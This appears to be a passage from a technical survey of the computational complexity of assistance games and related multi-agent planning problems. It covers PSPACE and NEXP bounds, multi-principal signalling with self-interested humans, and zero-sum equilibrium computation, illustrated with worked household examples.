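Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the complexity of their POMDP as "exponentially lower" than the NEXP-hard bound for Dec-POMDPs. They base this on the small number of hidden states, while noting that the coordinator has many more actions. The small number of hidden states doesn't by itself determine the complexity class, because the result that POMDPs are in PSPACE assumes that the input lists every action. A list of the coordinator's actions is exponentially longer than the description of the assistance game, so an algorithm whose memory is polynomial in the length of the list might need memory exponential in the length of the description.

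Polynomial memory is enough. There may be millions of prescriptions, but each has only |Θ| entries. An algorithm can try the prescriptions one at a time and store only the current one and the best value so far.

The belief is short as well. When Ana acts, the coordinator crosses out every type for which the table prescribed something else, so it only has to remember the set C of types that are left. Write b(θ) for the probability of θ at the start, δ for a prescription, and C[a_H] for the types in C to which δ assigns the action a_H. The most that the team can still earn from step t onwards, with each type counted at its original probability, is

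Wₜ(s, C) = max over δ and a_R of [ Σ b(θ) · R(s, δ(θ), a_R; θ) + Σ P(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · Wₜ₊₁(s′, C[a_H]) ].

The first sum runs over the types in C, and the second over Ana's actions and the next states.

The algorithm computes this with the same branch-by-branch search as for a single assistant. Each level of the search stores a state, a set of types, a prescription, an action and a running total. All of these have polynomial length, and so does the horizon. Deciding whether some joint plan has a value of at least K is therefore in PSPACE.

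This search uses little memory but would be very slow. With ten types, five actions each and 50 steps, it could go through more than 10³⁸⁴ combinations. With more memory, an algorithm can store the values Wₜ(s, C) in a table. Ten types have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so for 1,000 states the table has about 51 million entries, and filling in one entry may mean comparing 49 million choices. With three types, there are only 350,000 entries and 625 choices for each. For any fixed number of types, this method takes polynomial time, so the number of things Ana might want affects the running time much more than the size of the flat does.

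The table also shows that an assistance game is an MDP with |S| · 2^|Θ| states and a much shorter description. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) reports a similar result for compactly described MDPs in general. Deciding whether such an MDP has a policy with a given reward is PSPACE-complete if the policy may depend on the history and the horizon is no longer than the input.

The PSPACE argument works only if the input lists the types one by one. If Ana's tastes consist of 20 yes-or-no preferences, she has over a million types, and a prescription with a line for each is no longer short. The argument also requires that only Ana has private information and that the assistant sees every state and action. If she could act unobserved, or if the assistant learned things that she didn't, the coordinator would have to track what each of them might know.

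The comparison with NEXP also depends on the unproved assumption that PSPACE and NEXP are different. "Exponentially lower" fairly describes the known algorithms, which take exponential time for assistance games and doubly exponential time for general teams.

### What is still hard

The assistance game is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, which is a large class. Some of the evidence is older than the assistance game. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) studied an assistant whose human follows a fixed policy, which gives the probability of each action for every state and goal. The policy need not be a good one. The assistant sees the state and the human's actions but not the goal. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether the assistant can achieve a given reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect.

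Their proof uses the same logical formulas as the hardness proof for POMDPs. Ana's secret goal is one clause of the formula. She sets the "for every" variables at random, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables. Fern and colleagues call these games "quite pathological" because the assistant can learn practically nothing about Ana's goal from her actions until it is too late to help.

In the worst case, the problem is no easier when Ana does her best to help the assistant, as a small change to the construction shows. Chance now sets the "for every" variables in full view of both players, and Ana has only two actions, "wait" and "stop". Stopping ends the game. Both players get 1 if she stops just after a variable has taken a value that makes her clause true, and 0 if she stops at any other time.

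As long as the game is still going, Ana has only waited. From this the assistant can learn at most that her clause isn't true yet, and it can already see which clauses aren't true yet. As in the POMDP proof, it can therefore be certain of the reward exactly when the whole formula is true. So the assistance game is PSPACE-complete even with a perfectly cooperative human.

Fern and colleagues also looked for kinds of help that are easier to plan. In their helper-action model, the assistant guesses Ana's next action and prepares it, for example by opening a door or offering a shortcut to a folder. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Ana always accepts help that suits her goal.

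| Setting | What the assistant optimises | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance affects what happens | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| No chance, and a few suitable actions for each state and goal | Largest possible number of wrong guesses | NP-complete |
| No chance, and one suitable action for each state and goal | Largest possible number of wrong guesses | P |

A simple rule does well in all three settings. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything Ana has done so far, and prepares the action that suits the most goals on the list. After a wrong guess, it keeps only the goals that fit what Ana did instead. No other action suited more goals than the guess did, so each wrong guess at least halves the list. With 1,000 possible folders, the assistant guesses wrongly at most nine times, however long the task takes.

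Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a class of games where the human moves first and each goal can have an action that identifies it. They prove that in these games, one round of best responses gives an optimal plan for the whole horizon. But for assistance games in general, they still consider exact planning too slow to do while a robot runs.

In their example, a person builds one of two shapes out of blocks. The next block has to go on the side for the first shape, but it can go on the side or on top for the second. Suppose a robot gives the first shape a 25% probability and assumes the person is acting as if she were alone. If she puts a block on the side, its estimate rises only to 40%, so it builds the second shape, and nothing she can do at this point will stop it. A robot that expects her to teach would infer that she wants the first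 shape, because she would have put the block on top if she had wanted the second.

### One signal and one reply

Even a one-round game can be hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study games where Ana learns θ and acts, the assistant responds after seeing only her action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ana wants one of six dishes, all equally likely, and the only way she can tell the assistant is by leaving a red or a blue mug on the table. The assistant has time for one shopping trip:

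| Shopping trip | Dishes it provides for |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

They have to agree beforehand which trip each mug stands for. A greedy planner starts with trip A, because it covers the most dishes. Adding B or C covers only one more, for a total of five. The best plan uses B and C, which together cover all six. Ana leaves the red mug for dishes 1, 2 and 5 and the blue mug for the others.

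Ana's part of the plan is easy, since each type can pick the mug whose trip includes her dish. Choosing the trips is the hard part. With two mugs we can try every pair of trips, but with 50 mugs and 100 possible trips there are about 10²⁹ combinations.

This is the maximum coverage problem, in which we choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to assistance games, even if signals cost nothing and every reward is 0 or 1. So even then, it is NP-hard to find a plan that is guaranteed to be 70% as good as the best one.

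They prove a similar limit for players who learn over many rounds. Unless RP = NP, which most theorists doubt, no efficient learning algorithm can reliably approach more than 63% of what the best fixed plan would have earned. RP is the set of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve using random choices, never answering yes when the correct answer is no, and answering yes at least half the time when the correct answer is yes.

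When signals are free, greedy choice achieves at least 63% of the optimum. With k signals, each greedy choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum, so after k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum. This bound is 25% for two signals and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows. In the mug example, greedy choice reaches 83% of the optimum.

The choice is more complicated if Ana's signals have effects of their own, as when she signals by starting to cook. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues represent the assistant's policy as a set of signal-reply pairs, one for each signal. Adding a pair helps less when the set already contains other good pairs, and fast approximation methods can use this property. Their algorithm optimises over fractional mixtures of pairs, then randomly rounds the result to a definite policy.

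From this they build separate learning algorithms for the human and the assistant. Over T rounds, the total reward falls short of 63% of the best fixed plan's reward by an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round disappears. If the two agree on a code in advance, it grows only as √T. (Ana's goals may change from round to round, but the changes can't depend on what the players do.)

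### Helping with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Worst-case results don't prevent an assistant from being useful. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained one for a building game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The grid has 1,100 positions and ten types of block, including air. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so no computer could list them, let alone write a prescription for each.

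Laidlaw and colleagues make the problem easier by replacing the human with a fixed model of how people act. As in the work of Fern and colleagues, this leaves a POMDP in which the assistant is the only agent. The assistant looks for a good response to the model instead of the best joint plan.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. But it must be given the rules and the goal of the game, and an assistant isn't given the goal or the human's next action. AssistanceZero's network therefore has two more outputs, which predict them. The goal prediction gives a probability for each type of block at each position. This takes 11,000 numbers instead of 10⁴⁰⁰, but it ignores how the positions depend on one another.

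When the simulated human built alone, it finished 71% of the house and placed or removed blocks about 200 times. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced an assistant that contributed nothing, and the best variant Laidlaw and colleagues tried built 7% of the house. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27%. Together, it and the human finished 80% of the house, and the human needed 158 actions.

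They also tested the assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert got 1.7, and a human expert got 4.0. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

These experiments don't measure how close the assistant comes to the best possible one, and the human expert was clearly better. But they suggest that the worst case may matter little here because houses have a lot of structure. Someone who digs the outline of a foundation almost certainly wants the rest of it dug out too. Ana's early actions therefore reveal a great deal about her goal, whereas early actions in the games from the hardness proofs reveal almost nothing in time to help.

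### When the assistant has private information too

So far, Ana has known everything the assistant knows. But a real assistant might read emails or files she hasn't opened. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which both players may have private observations and Ana still has her private θ.

These games are Dec-POMDPs with two agents, so the general upper bound applies. The lower bound also applies, because any two-agent Dec-POMDP is a partially observable assistance game with a single type. In the tiling game, for example, Ana and the assistant both know exactly what they want, but planning is still NEXP-hard.

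Private observations can also change how an assistant should help. In one of the paper's examples, Ana wants to install a piece of software and sees a list of the available versions. The assistant knows which versions work with her other programs, but it can't send her a message and can only hide versions from the list. The best plan is to hide the ones that won't work, so that Ana can pick any version she sees. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal plan requires the assistant to hide information in this way.

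If the assistant knows nothing that Ana doesn't, there is always an optimal plan in which it hides nothing. The same is true if it can send her unlimited free messages, but in practice reading messages takes Ana time and effort, and she may misunderstand them.

The assistant could make planning easier by ignoring its private information, but Ana would then make worse choices. If the list shows six versions and only two of them work, for example, she would pick a working one only a third of the time.

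## What changes when the people served want different things

When an assistant serves Ben as well as Ana, more people have private information, and what they want may conflict. To tell these effects apart, we can first add Ben with the same goals as Ana, then let their goals differ.

### Several people with one goal

Suppose Ana and Ben are cooking with the assistant, and each has an allergy that the others don't know about. All three want a dinner that everyone can eat. Explaining an allergy takes a turn that could have been used for cooking. Each person's type, here their allergy, stays fixed for the evening, and everyone sees the state of the kitchen and what the others do.

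The coordinator from the one-person case still works here, except that it now gives Ben a prescription too. The coordinator is part of a general method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) set out in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, the preprint of their 2013 article.

This rules out no joint plan, because once we fix the common information, each plan reduces to one prescription per agent, which the coordinator could have issued. As before, the agents can carry out the coordinator's strategy without a real coordinator.

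The coordinator's belief rests on common information alone, so everybody can compute it and get the same answer. Ana's own belief about the evening may differ from Ben's, so if she relied on it, she would also need a belief about his belief. With the coordinator's belief, Ana still can't predict exactly what Ben will do, but she knows the rule that turns his private information into an action.

The method can also save work. Suppose two agents each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each agent has 16 plans, so there are 256 joint plans. The coordinator can treat each value of the shared bit separately and compare 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total.

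Over several steps, the method requires that the common information never shrinks, because otherwise the coordinator couldn't keep its belief up to date. This condition holds in the kitchen. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP, and its hidden state is the state of the kitchen together with both people's types. The coordinator still only has to keep a list of the types that remain possible, but now it keeps one list for each person.

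The branch-by-branch search from the one-person case therefore still needs only polynomial memory. Deciding whether some joint plan reaches a given value remains PSPACE-complete, because the one-person game is the special case in which Ben has a single type and nothing to do.

The amount of computation grows with the number of people. The numbers below are for a problem with 1,000 states, 50 steps, three types and five actions per person, and five actions for the assistant.

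| People | Combinations of types | Values to compute | Choices to compare for each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 350,000 | 625 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.45 million | 78,125 |
| 3 | 27 | 17 million | 9.8 million |
| 5 | 243 | 840 million | 153 billion |

This growth is exponential, but so is the growth of the full tables that describe the game, which need an entry for every joint action and every combination of types. For a fixed number of types per person, the running time is still polynomial in the size of those tables. (If the game has a more compact description, that is little comfort.)

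Adding a second person also rules out a shortcut that works with Ana alone, which is to fix a plan for the assistant and then choose the best action for each of her types separately. Once Ben is there, his best table and Ana's depend on each other. We could improve the two tables in turn until no change to either one helps, but Nayyar and colleagues point out that the result is generally not the best joint plan. Ana and Ben may end up like the pair who both set up dinner in the garden when the kitchen would have been ten times better.

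### When people keep learning things privately

Suppose Ana and Ben still agree about everything, but each keeps receiving private observations. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two rescuers. A victim is behind one of two doors, and each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. If they split up, the team gets a penalty.

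A planner who saw both signals could score 6 on average. If the penalty for splitting up is 2, the rescuers should follow their own signals, which gives them 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals gives −0.4, so they do better by ignoring the signals and always entering the same door, which averages 0. In that case they lose the whole benefit of their information, even though there is no conflict between them.

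Private observations also make the prescriptions much longer, because Ana's table now needs a line for every private history instead of every type.

The general bound for teams therefore applies again, and planning for several people with one goal and private observations is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of people. To see why it is this hard, suppose Ana and Ben play the tiling game while the assistant does nothing. If their actions are public, they might use them to tell each other their positions, but a heavy enough penalty for doing anything except waiting prevents this.

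A team would not have this difficulty if its members could send each other messages without limit or penalty. But when Ana and Ben want different things, they may have reasons not to share what they know.

### One assistant, several payoffs

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) defined a model for this situation, in which a principal is a person on whose behalf the assistant acts. The game has N humans and one assistant, who act in a world with states, actions and transition probabilities as before. Human i tries to maximise a reward function Rᵢ, which the assistant doesn't know. The assistant tries to maximise W(R₁, …, R_N), where W is a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's payoffs into one number. W might be the sum of the payoffs or the lowest payoff.

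Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) describe such a game as "no longer fully cooperative" in a second paper with the same main title. They mostly study a version in which the humans first demonstrate what they like and the assistant then acts for all of them. Even if Ana and Ben give their demonstrations in separate rooms, they are playing a game with each other, because each demonstration affects what the assistant does for both.

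Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the assistant needs. Suppose Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would choose it. If each demonstrates only their favourite, the assistant never learns that the middle option is a good compromise.

A smaller example shows a different problem, caused by dishonesty. The assistant has to book either a concert (option A) or a football match (option B) for Ana and Ben. Ana is either keen on the concert or lukewarm, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Everything else in this table is common knowledge.

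| | Concert (A) | Football (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, if keen | 4 | 0 |
| Ana, if lukewarm | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 |

Ana can send the assistant a free message, "keen" or "lukewarm", and the assistant then picks the option with the higher expected total. Nobody can make payments or binding promises.

If Ana also wants to maximise the total, she tells the truth. The assistant books the concert when she is keen, for a total of 4, and football when she is lukewarm, for a total of 2. The expected total is 3.

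If Ana cares only about her own payoff, she wants the concert whether she is keen or lukewarm. When she is lukewarm, telling the truth gets her 0 and lying gets her 1, so she always says "keen". The assistant therefore learns nothing from her message and still thinks she is keen with probability 1/2. The expected total payoff is 2.5 for the concert and 2 for football, so it always books the concert. Ana's average payoff has risen from 2 to 2.5, while Ben's has fallen from 1 to 0.

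A cleverer code would not help. Both types of Ana choose whichever message makes the concert most likely, so in equilibrium every message she uses must make it equally likely. The probability the assistant assigns to her being keen averages 1/2 across her messages, so it must be 1/2 or more after at least one of them. The assistant then books the concert for certain, so it must also do so after every other message she uses.

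Ana sending useless messages and the assistant ignoring them can be an equilibrium even when they share a goal. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the assistant would learn nothing by listening and Ana would be ignored whatever she said. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. When the two share a goal, telling the truth is also an equilibrium, and they can agree on it beforehand, but no equilibrium reaches 3 when their goals conflict.

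The temptation to lie can even hurt Ana. Suppose she is keen with probability only 1/4. The concert is worth 1.75 on average, so the assistant books football unless she can convince it that she is keen. She can't, because she would also claim to be keen if she were lukewarm. She therefore always gets 0, whereas she would get 1 on average if the assistant could rely on her to be honest.

### Why the coordinator no longer works

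With conflicting payoffs, the coordinator can still write down the plan that is worth 3, in which Ana's prescription is to say "keen" if she is keen and "lukewarm" if she is lukewarm. But a lukewarm Ana gains 1 by disobeying, so the coordinator can't rely on her to follow it. The method for teams assumes that agents follow their prescriptions automatically, which is reasonable if the best plan for the team is also the best for each of them.

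To consider only prescriptions that Ana would want to follow, we have to know how the assistant will respond to her message, because that determines whether she wants to follow them. The assistant's response depends on what it believes after hearing the message, and that belief depends on which types of Ana would have sent it. Her choice and the assistant's belief therefore have to be consistent with each other.

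Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note the same dependence when the assistant serves one person, but in that case a single maximisation is over both the person's policy and the assistant's response. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the one-person game as a signalling game in which the receiver aims to maximise the sender's utility. When the assistant serves both Ana and Ben, it also gives weight to Ben's payoff, so Ana may want to mislead it.

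This circularity also hinders backward induction (planning backwards from the last step). In a team, the coordinator always knows how a message will change the belief, because it chose the prescription that produced the message.

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) explains why working backwards from a list of common beliefs can miss profitable deviations in a game. Suppose the assistant expects Ana to be honest, but she secretly switches to always saying "keen". The assistant becomes certain that she is keen, although someone who knew her new rule would still put the probability at 1/2. If the game continues, Ana's best next move may depend on both the assistant's mistaken belief and the correct one, so one common belief is no longer enough to describe the situation.

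For a team, Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues solve this by assuming at first that the agents can see each other's prescriptions. They find the best plan for that easier problem, then show that the agents can carry it out without seeing the prescriptions, because each can calculate the others'. This works because no one on the team departs from the plan. In a game, an equilibrium also depends on what would happen if a player departed from it.

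In the version where Ana is keen with probability 1/4, honesty is an equilibrium if the assistant can see her rule for choosing messages and the rule can't involve chance. If her rule were to always say "keen", the assistant would ignore the message and book football, so she does better with an honest rule, which gives her 1 on average. Honesty is not an equilibrium if the assistant sees only the message. When it expects honesty, she can switch to always saying "keen" without its knowledge and get the concert every time, which raises her average to 1.75.

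In some games the common belief doesn't depend on anyone's strategy, and backward induction works again. When the belief does depend on strategies, one option is to look only for equilibria of a particular form. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, start from perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response given the players' beliefs and the beliefs are consistent with the strategies. They define a subclass of these equilibria based on common information and show how to search for its members by backward induction. But they prove existence for only some of the games they study, whereas a finite team game always has a best plan.

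### When people disagree only a little

In the concert example, Ana's message carries no information because she wants the same option whatever her type. When the disagreement is smaller, a message can carry some information.

Suppose only Ana has read the weather forecast, so only she knows which heating setting, on a dial from 0 to 10, would be the best compromise tonight. Every setting is equally likely to be the best compromise. Ana prefers a setting half a point below it, and Ben prefers one half a point above it. Each person's discomfort is the square of the distance between the actual setting and their favourite. The assistant aims to minimise their total discomfort, which is lowest at the compromise.

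If the assistant believed any number Ana named, she would name one that was half a point too low. Once the assistant learned to correct for this, she would go lower still, until precise messages no longer meant anything. Vague messages can still be informative, because exaggerating would then lead the assistant to choose a much lower setting, which may be too low even for her.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how vague the messages have to be. As Garrido-Merchán explains, if the possible settings run from 0 to 1 and the sender's favourite is always a distance b from the receiver's, an equilibrium can have N different messages only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. A difference of half a point on the dial makes b equal to 0.05, which allows at most three messages, meaning "below 5.3", "between 5.3 and 8.7" and "above 8.7". At exactly 5.3, Ana would like 4.8, which is equally far from the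 assistant's responses to the first two messages, 2.7 and 7.

If Ana and Ben are each one point away from the compromise, only two messages are possible. If they are each two and a half points or more away, Ana can't tell the assistant anything useful. A longer message or a faster connection doesn't help, because the disagreement causes the limit.

### Adding up the payoffs

One might object that an assistant maximising a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's payoffs already has a single objective, so we could treat the whole game as a team game with that sum as the shared payoff.

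We can compute the best joint plan for the weighted sum. In the concert example with equal weights, that plan is worth 3, which is an upper limit on what any equilibrium can achieve. But the weights determine only the assistant's objective, and Ana still wants the concert.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. Suppose the assistant counts Ben's payoff w times as much as Ana's. If w is below 0.5, it should book the concert even if she is lukewarm, and if w is above 2, it should book football even if she is keen. In either case, it doesn't need to know her type. If w is between 0.5 and 2, the right choice depends on her type, and she has a reason to hide it.

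People can also exaggerate to move a compromise towards what they want. Suppose Ana likes the flat at 18 degrees and Ben likes it at 22, and the assistant sets the heating to the average of the temperatures they demonstrate. If both are honest, it chooses 20. But Ben can demonstrate 26, which raises the average to 22. Ana can respond with 10, and so on. If the thermostat only goes from 10 to 30, they end up at those two extremes, and the average is 20 again. If Ben's favourite were 21, they would still end up at the extremes and get 20, although the right compromise would be 19.5.

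Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that misleading demonstrations also work against a common method of learning from demonstrations, which matches the average of what people do. A person can compute their best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not prevent this manipulation. How much they gain depends on what the other person values. In a simulation by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, a person did best by being honest when their partner valued some of the same things, but did better by exaggerating when their partner valued something else entirely.

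Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues use a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 to examine whether the assistant could combine the demonstrations in a way that nobody can exploit. They assume that the demonstrations have little direct effect on people's payoffs, that any preferences are possible, and that the assistant's rule doesn't involve chance. Under these assumptions, everyone can have a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if the rule allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. A vote between the concert and football is such a rule, but it can't take into account how strongly Ana prefers one to the other.

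Whether Ana tells the truth depends on how much she cares about Ben. If she gives his payoff more than half the weight she gives her own, she prefers that he get his football match when she is lukewarm about the concert, but still prefers the concert when she is keen. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, and the expected total is 3 again.

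## Which question to ask when payoffs differ, and how hard each is

With a shared payoff, the only question is how good the best joint plan is. Once payoffs differ, there are several. We could ask whether some plan benefits everyone, whether one side can protect itself against anything the other side does, what a game between two opponents is worth to each of them, or how good an equilibrium can be. These questions can have different answers in the same game, and they aren't equally hard. (Finding any equilibrium at all, good or bad, is a separate problem.)

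### Can everyone come out ahead?

The first question is whether there is a joint plan δ with Vᵢ(δ) > 0 for every agent i. The zero threshold is a convention, since we can shift any other threshold to zero by subtracting a constant from the agent's reward.

This question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. It is in NEXP because a machine can guess a joint plan and check it as before, now computing one value per agent. It is NEXP-hard because a team with one shared payoff is a special case. Conflicting payoffs therefore don't make the question harder.

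But we learn less from a "yes" here than we do for a team, because the plan need not be an equilibrium. In the concert example, where Ana is keen with probability 1/2, the honest plan gives her 2 on average and Ben 1, so the answer is yes. Yet Ben gets 0 in every equilibrium. Such a plan is useful only if somebody can enforce it.

### Can one team win whatever the other does?

When the agents are divided into two teams, the question is whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive payoff, whatever policies the second team chooses. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that this problem is complete for NEXP^NP if each team has at least two members.

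A machine for NEXP^NP can guess an exponentially long solution, like a machine for NEXP, but it can also call a solver for NP problems. The solver helps a great deal because the machine has time to write exponentially long inputs for it. The machine can guess a plan for the first team and then use the solver to check whether the second team has a plan that defeats it. The class contains NEXP, and most theorists expect it to be larger.

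The upper bound follows this outline:

1. Guess the first team's policies.
2. Build a new game in which those policies are part of the transition probabilities, so that only the second team still has choices to make. Each state of the new game records the whole history, which makes the game exponentially larger.
3. Ask the solver whether the second team has policies that leave someone on the first team with zero or less. A policy for the second team is now no longer than the description of the new game, so this is an NP question. Accept if the answer is no.

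For the lower bound, Goldsmith and Mundhenk extend the tiling puzzle to two squares. The question becomes whether the first square has a valid filling whose bottom row can't be the top row of any valid filling of the second square. Ana and the assistant answer for the first square, and Ben and a friend answer for the second. Ana and the assistant's payoff is the sum of three parts:

| What the game checks | Payoff to Ana and the assistant |
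|---|---|
| Their own square | 1 if it is valid, a large penalty if not |
| The opponents' square | −1 if it is valid, more if not |
| The row where the squares meet | 0 if the two teams agree on it, more if not |

If the opponents can continue the filling, the total is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If they can't, they fail at least one check, and the total is positive. So Ana and the assistant can secure a positive payoff exactly when they know a filling that nobody can continue. Each team needs two members for the same reason as in the original tiling game.

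### Why it matters whether the agents can toss coins

In this result, all policies are deterministic. This restriction doesn't lower the best payoff a team can get when it plays alone, but it can lower it a lot when the team faces an opponent.

This household example is adapted from *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A parcel is in the hall or the shed, with equal probability, and only Ana knows which. She says "hall" or "shed", and both the assistant and Ben hear her. The assistant and Ben then each search one place. Ana and the assistant get 1 if the assistant finds the parcel and Ben doesn't, and −1 otherwise.

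| How Ana and the assistant choose | What they can secure on average |
|---|---|
| A fixed plan, which Ben may have worked out | −1 |
| Each tosses coins separately | −1/2 |
| They toss a coin together beforehand and keep the result secret | 0 |

With the shared coin, Ana tells the truth on heads and lies on tails, so the assistant always knows where to look, while Ben learns nothing and is right half the time. If the team got a quarter of a point for playing, it could guarantee a positive payoff with the shared coin but not in the other two cases.

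### One opponent or several

Goldsmith and Mundhenk left two cases open: one agent against one, and one against many.

The second step of the algorithm is easier when there is only one opponent. Once the first team's policies are fixed, the opponent faces a single-agent planning problem. We can find the most damaging reply in exponential time by going through every possible history, so the algorithm doesn't need an NP solver and the problem is in NEXP. For a team of two or more against one opponent, the problem is also NEXP-hard, because it includes games in which the opponent has nothing to do.

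One against one is NEXP-hard too, as long as policies are deterministic. Suppose Ana alone claims to know a valid filling of the grid, and Ben tries to expose her:

1. Ben chooses two neighbouring squares and predicts which tiles Ana would put there. He has to predict two tiles that don't fit together.
2. Chance picks one of the two squares and shows it to Ana. Ben doesn't learn which one, and Ana doesn't learn his prediction.
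3. Ana names a tile. She loses 1 if Ben predicted it and gains 3 if he didn't.

If Ana's filling is valid, at least one of Ben's two predictions is wrong, so she gains at least 1 on average. If it has a flaw, Ben can point to it and she loses 1. She can therefore secure a positive payoff exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Ben enters the position bit by bit, starting with the last bit, so the process can work out the neighbouring position as it goes without storing either one. If he breaks the rules, Ana gets 3.)

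This game becomes trivial if Ana may choose tiles at random. Even with only two types of tile, she then gains 1 on average, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Without randomness, the game is hard only because Ben can predict what she will do.

The remaining case, one agent against several, is NEXP-hard because it includes games in which all but one of the opponents are idle. The general upper bound places it in NEXP^NP.

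Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, objects that the question treats opponents as willing to ruin themselves to hurt the first team. Allen asks for a plan that works against every reply from which all the opponents also gain. At least one reply must give the first team a positive payoff, so that the plan can't succeed merely because the opponents never gain. According to the paper's theorem, this version is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size, including one player against one.

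When both teams have at least two members, this follows easily from the earlier result. If we give each opponent a bonus so large that they always gain, Allen's question becomes the original one.

However, the theorem is doubtful for a single opponent. We can work backwards through the possible histories to list every pair of payoffs, one for the opponent and one for a member of the first team, that the opponent can bring about. There are at most exponentially many different pairs, because the probabilities and rewards in the tables have a limited number of digits. We can therefore check a guessed plan in exponential time, so this case is in NEXP and can't be NEXP^NP-complete unless NEXP = NEXP^NP.

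Allen's proof leaves out many details and also has a gap here. The two opponents each get a random square and name a tile, and both receive 1 if the tiles are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Tiles on different squares that aren't adjacent always count as consistent. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, two random squares are the same or adjacent only about five times in a million, so players who don't know a valid filling can average almost 1.

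### What is a zero-sum game worth?

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever Ana gains, Ben loses. If both can randomise, the most Ana can guarantee herself equals the least Ben can hold her to. This amount is the value of the game, and Ana gets it in every equilibrium. The decision problem is whether the value is at least K.

To compute it, we can write the POSG out as a tree with a branch for every action and observation. The tree is exponentially large. With two actions and two observations per player, the game can go about a trillion ways in ten steps, even if we ignore the hidden states.

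We also need a compact way to describe a randomised policy. Each player has about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ deterministic policies in this game, too many to list a probability for each. The sequence form, which Romanovskii discovered and von Stengel later rediscovered, instead uses one number for every sequence of a player's own observations and actions. That number is the probability that the player chooses all the actions in the sequence when its observations arise. This game needs 699,051 such numbers per player.

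Write x for Ana's numbers. They have to satisfy two conditions:

x(∅) = 1, and x(σ) = Σₐ x(σa) at every decision point.

Here ∅ is the empty sequence, σ is the sequence that leads to the decision point, and σa is σ followed by action a. If Ana turns up the heating with probability 0.6, for example, then the probabilities of everything she might do next also have to add up to 0.6. If y is the same list for Ben, Ana's expected payoff is

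U(x, y) = Σ_z p(z) · u(z) · x(σ_A(z)) · y(σ_B(z)),

where z runs over the ways the game can go, p(z) is the probability of the chance events in z, u(z) is Ana's payoff, and σ_A(z) and σ_B(z) are what the two players see and do.

This is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. We can therefore find the maximum over x of the minimum over y with a single linear program (maximising a linear expression under linear constraints) whose size is polynomial in the size of the tree. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) credits this polynomial-time method to Koller and colleagues in 1994. Since the tree is exponentially larger than the POSG, the value problem is in EXP.

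Two opponents are therefore easier to plan for than two partners, unless EXP equals NEXP. Both problems use the same expression U(x, y), but partners want to maximise it over x and y together. In the dinner example, if Ana chooses the kitchen with probability x and the assistant chooses it with probability y, the shared payoff is 10xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). An algorithm that makes small improvements can get stuck at x = y = 0, the worse equilibrium, where both choose the garden. In a zero-sum game, the payoff Ana can guarantee is a concave function of x, so a policy that she can't improve by small changes is the best one.

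It is less clear whether the problem really needs exponential time. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied games in which two opponents exchange messages with a referee. The referee is a program that runs in polynomial time and declares a winner at the end. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, sums up which problems such games can represent:

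| What the players know | Class |
|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE |
| Both have private information and remember all of it | EXP |
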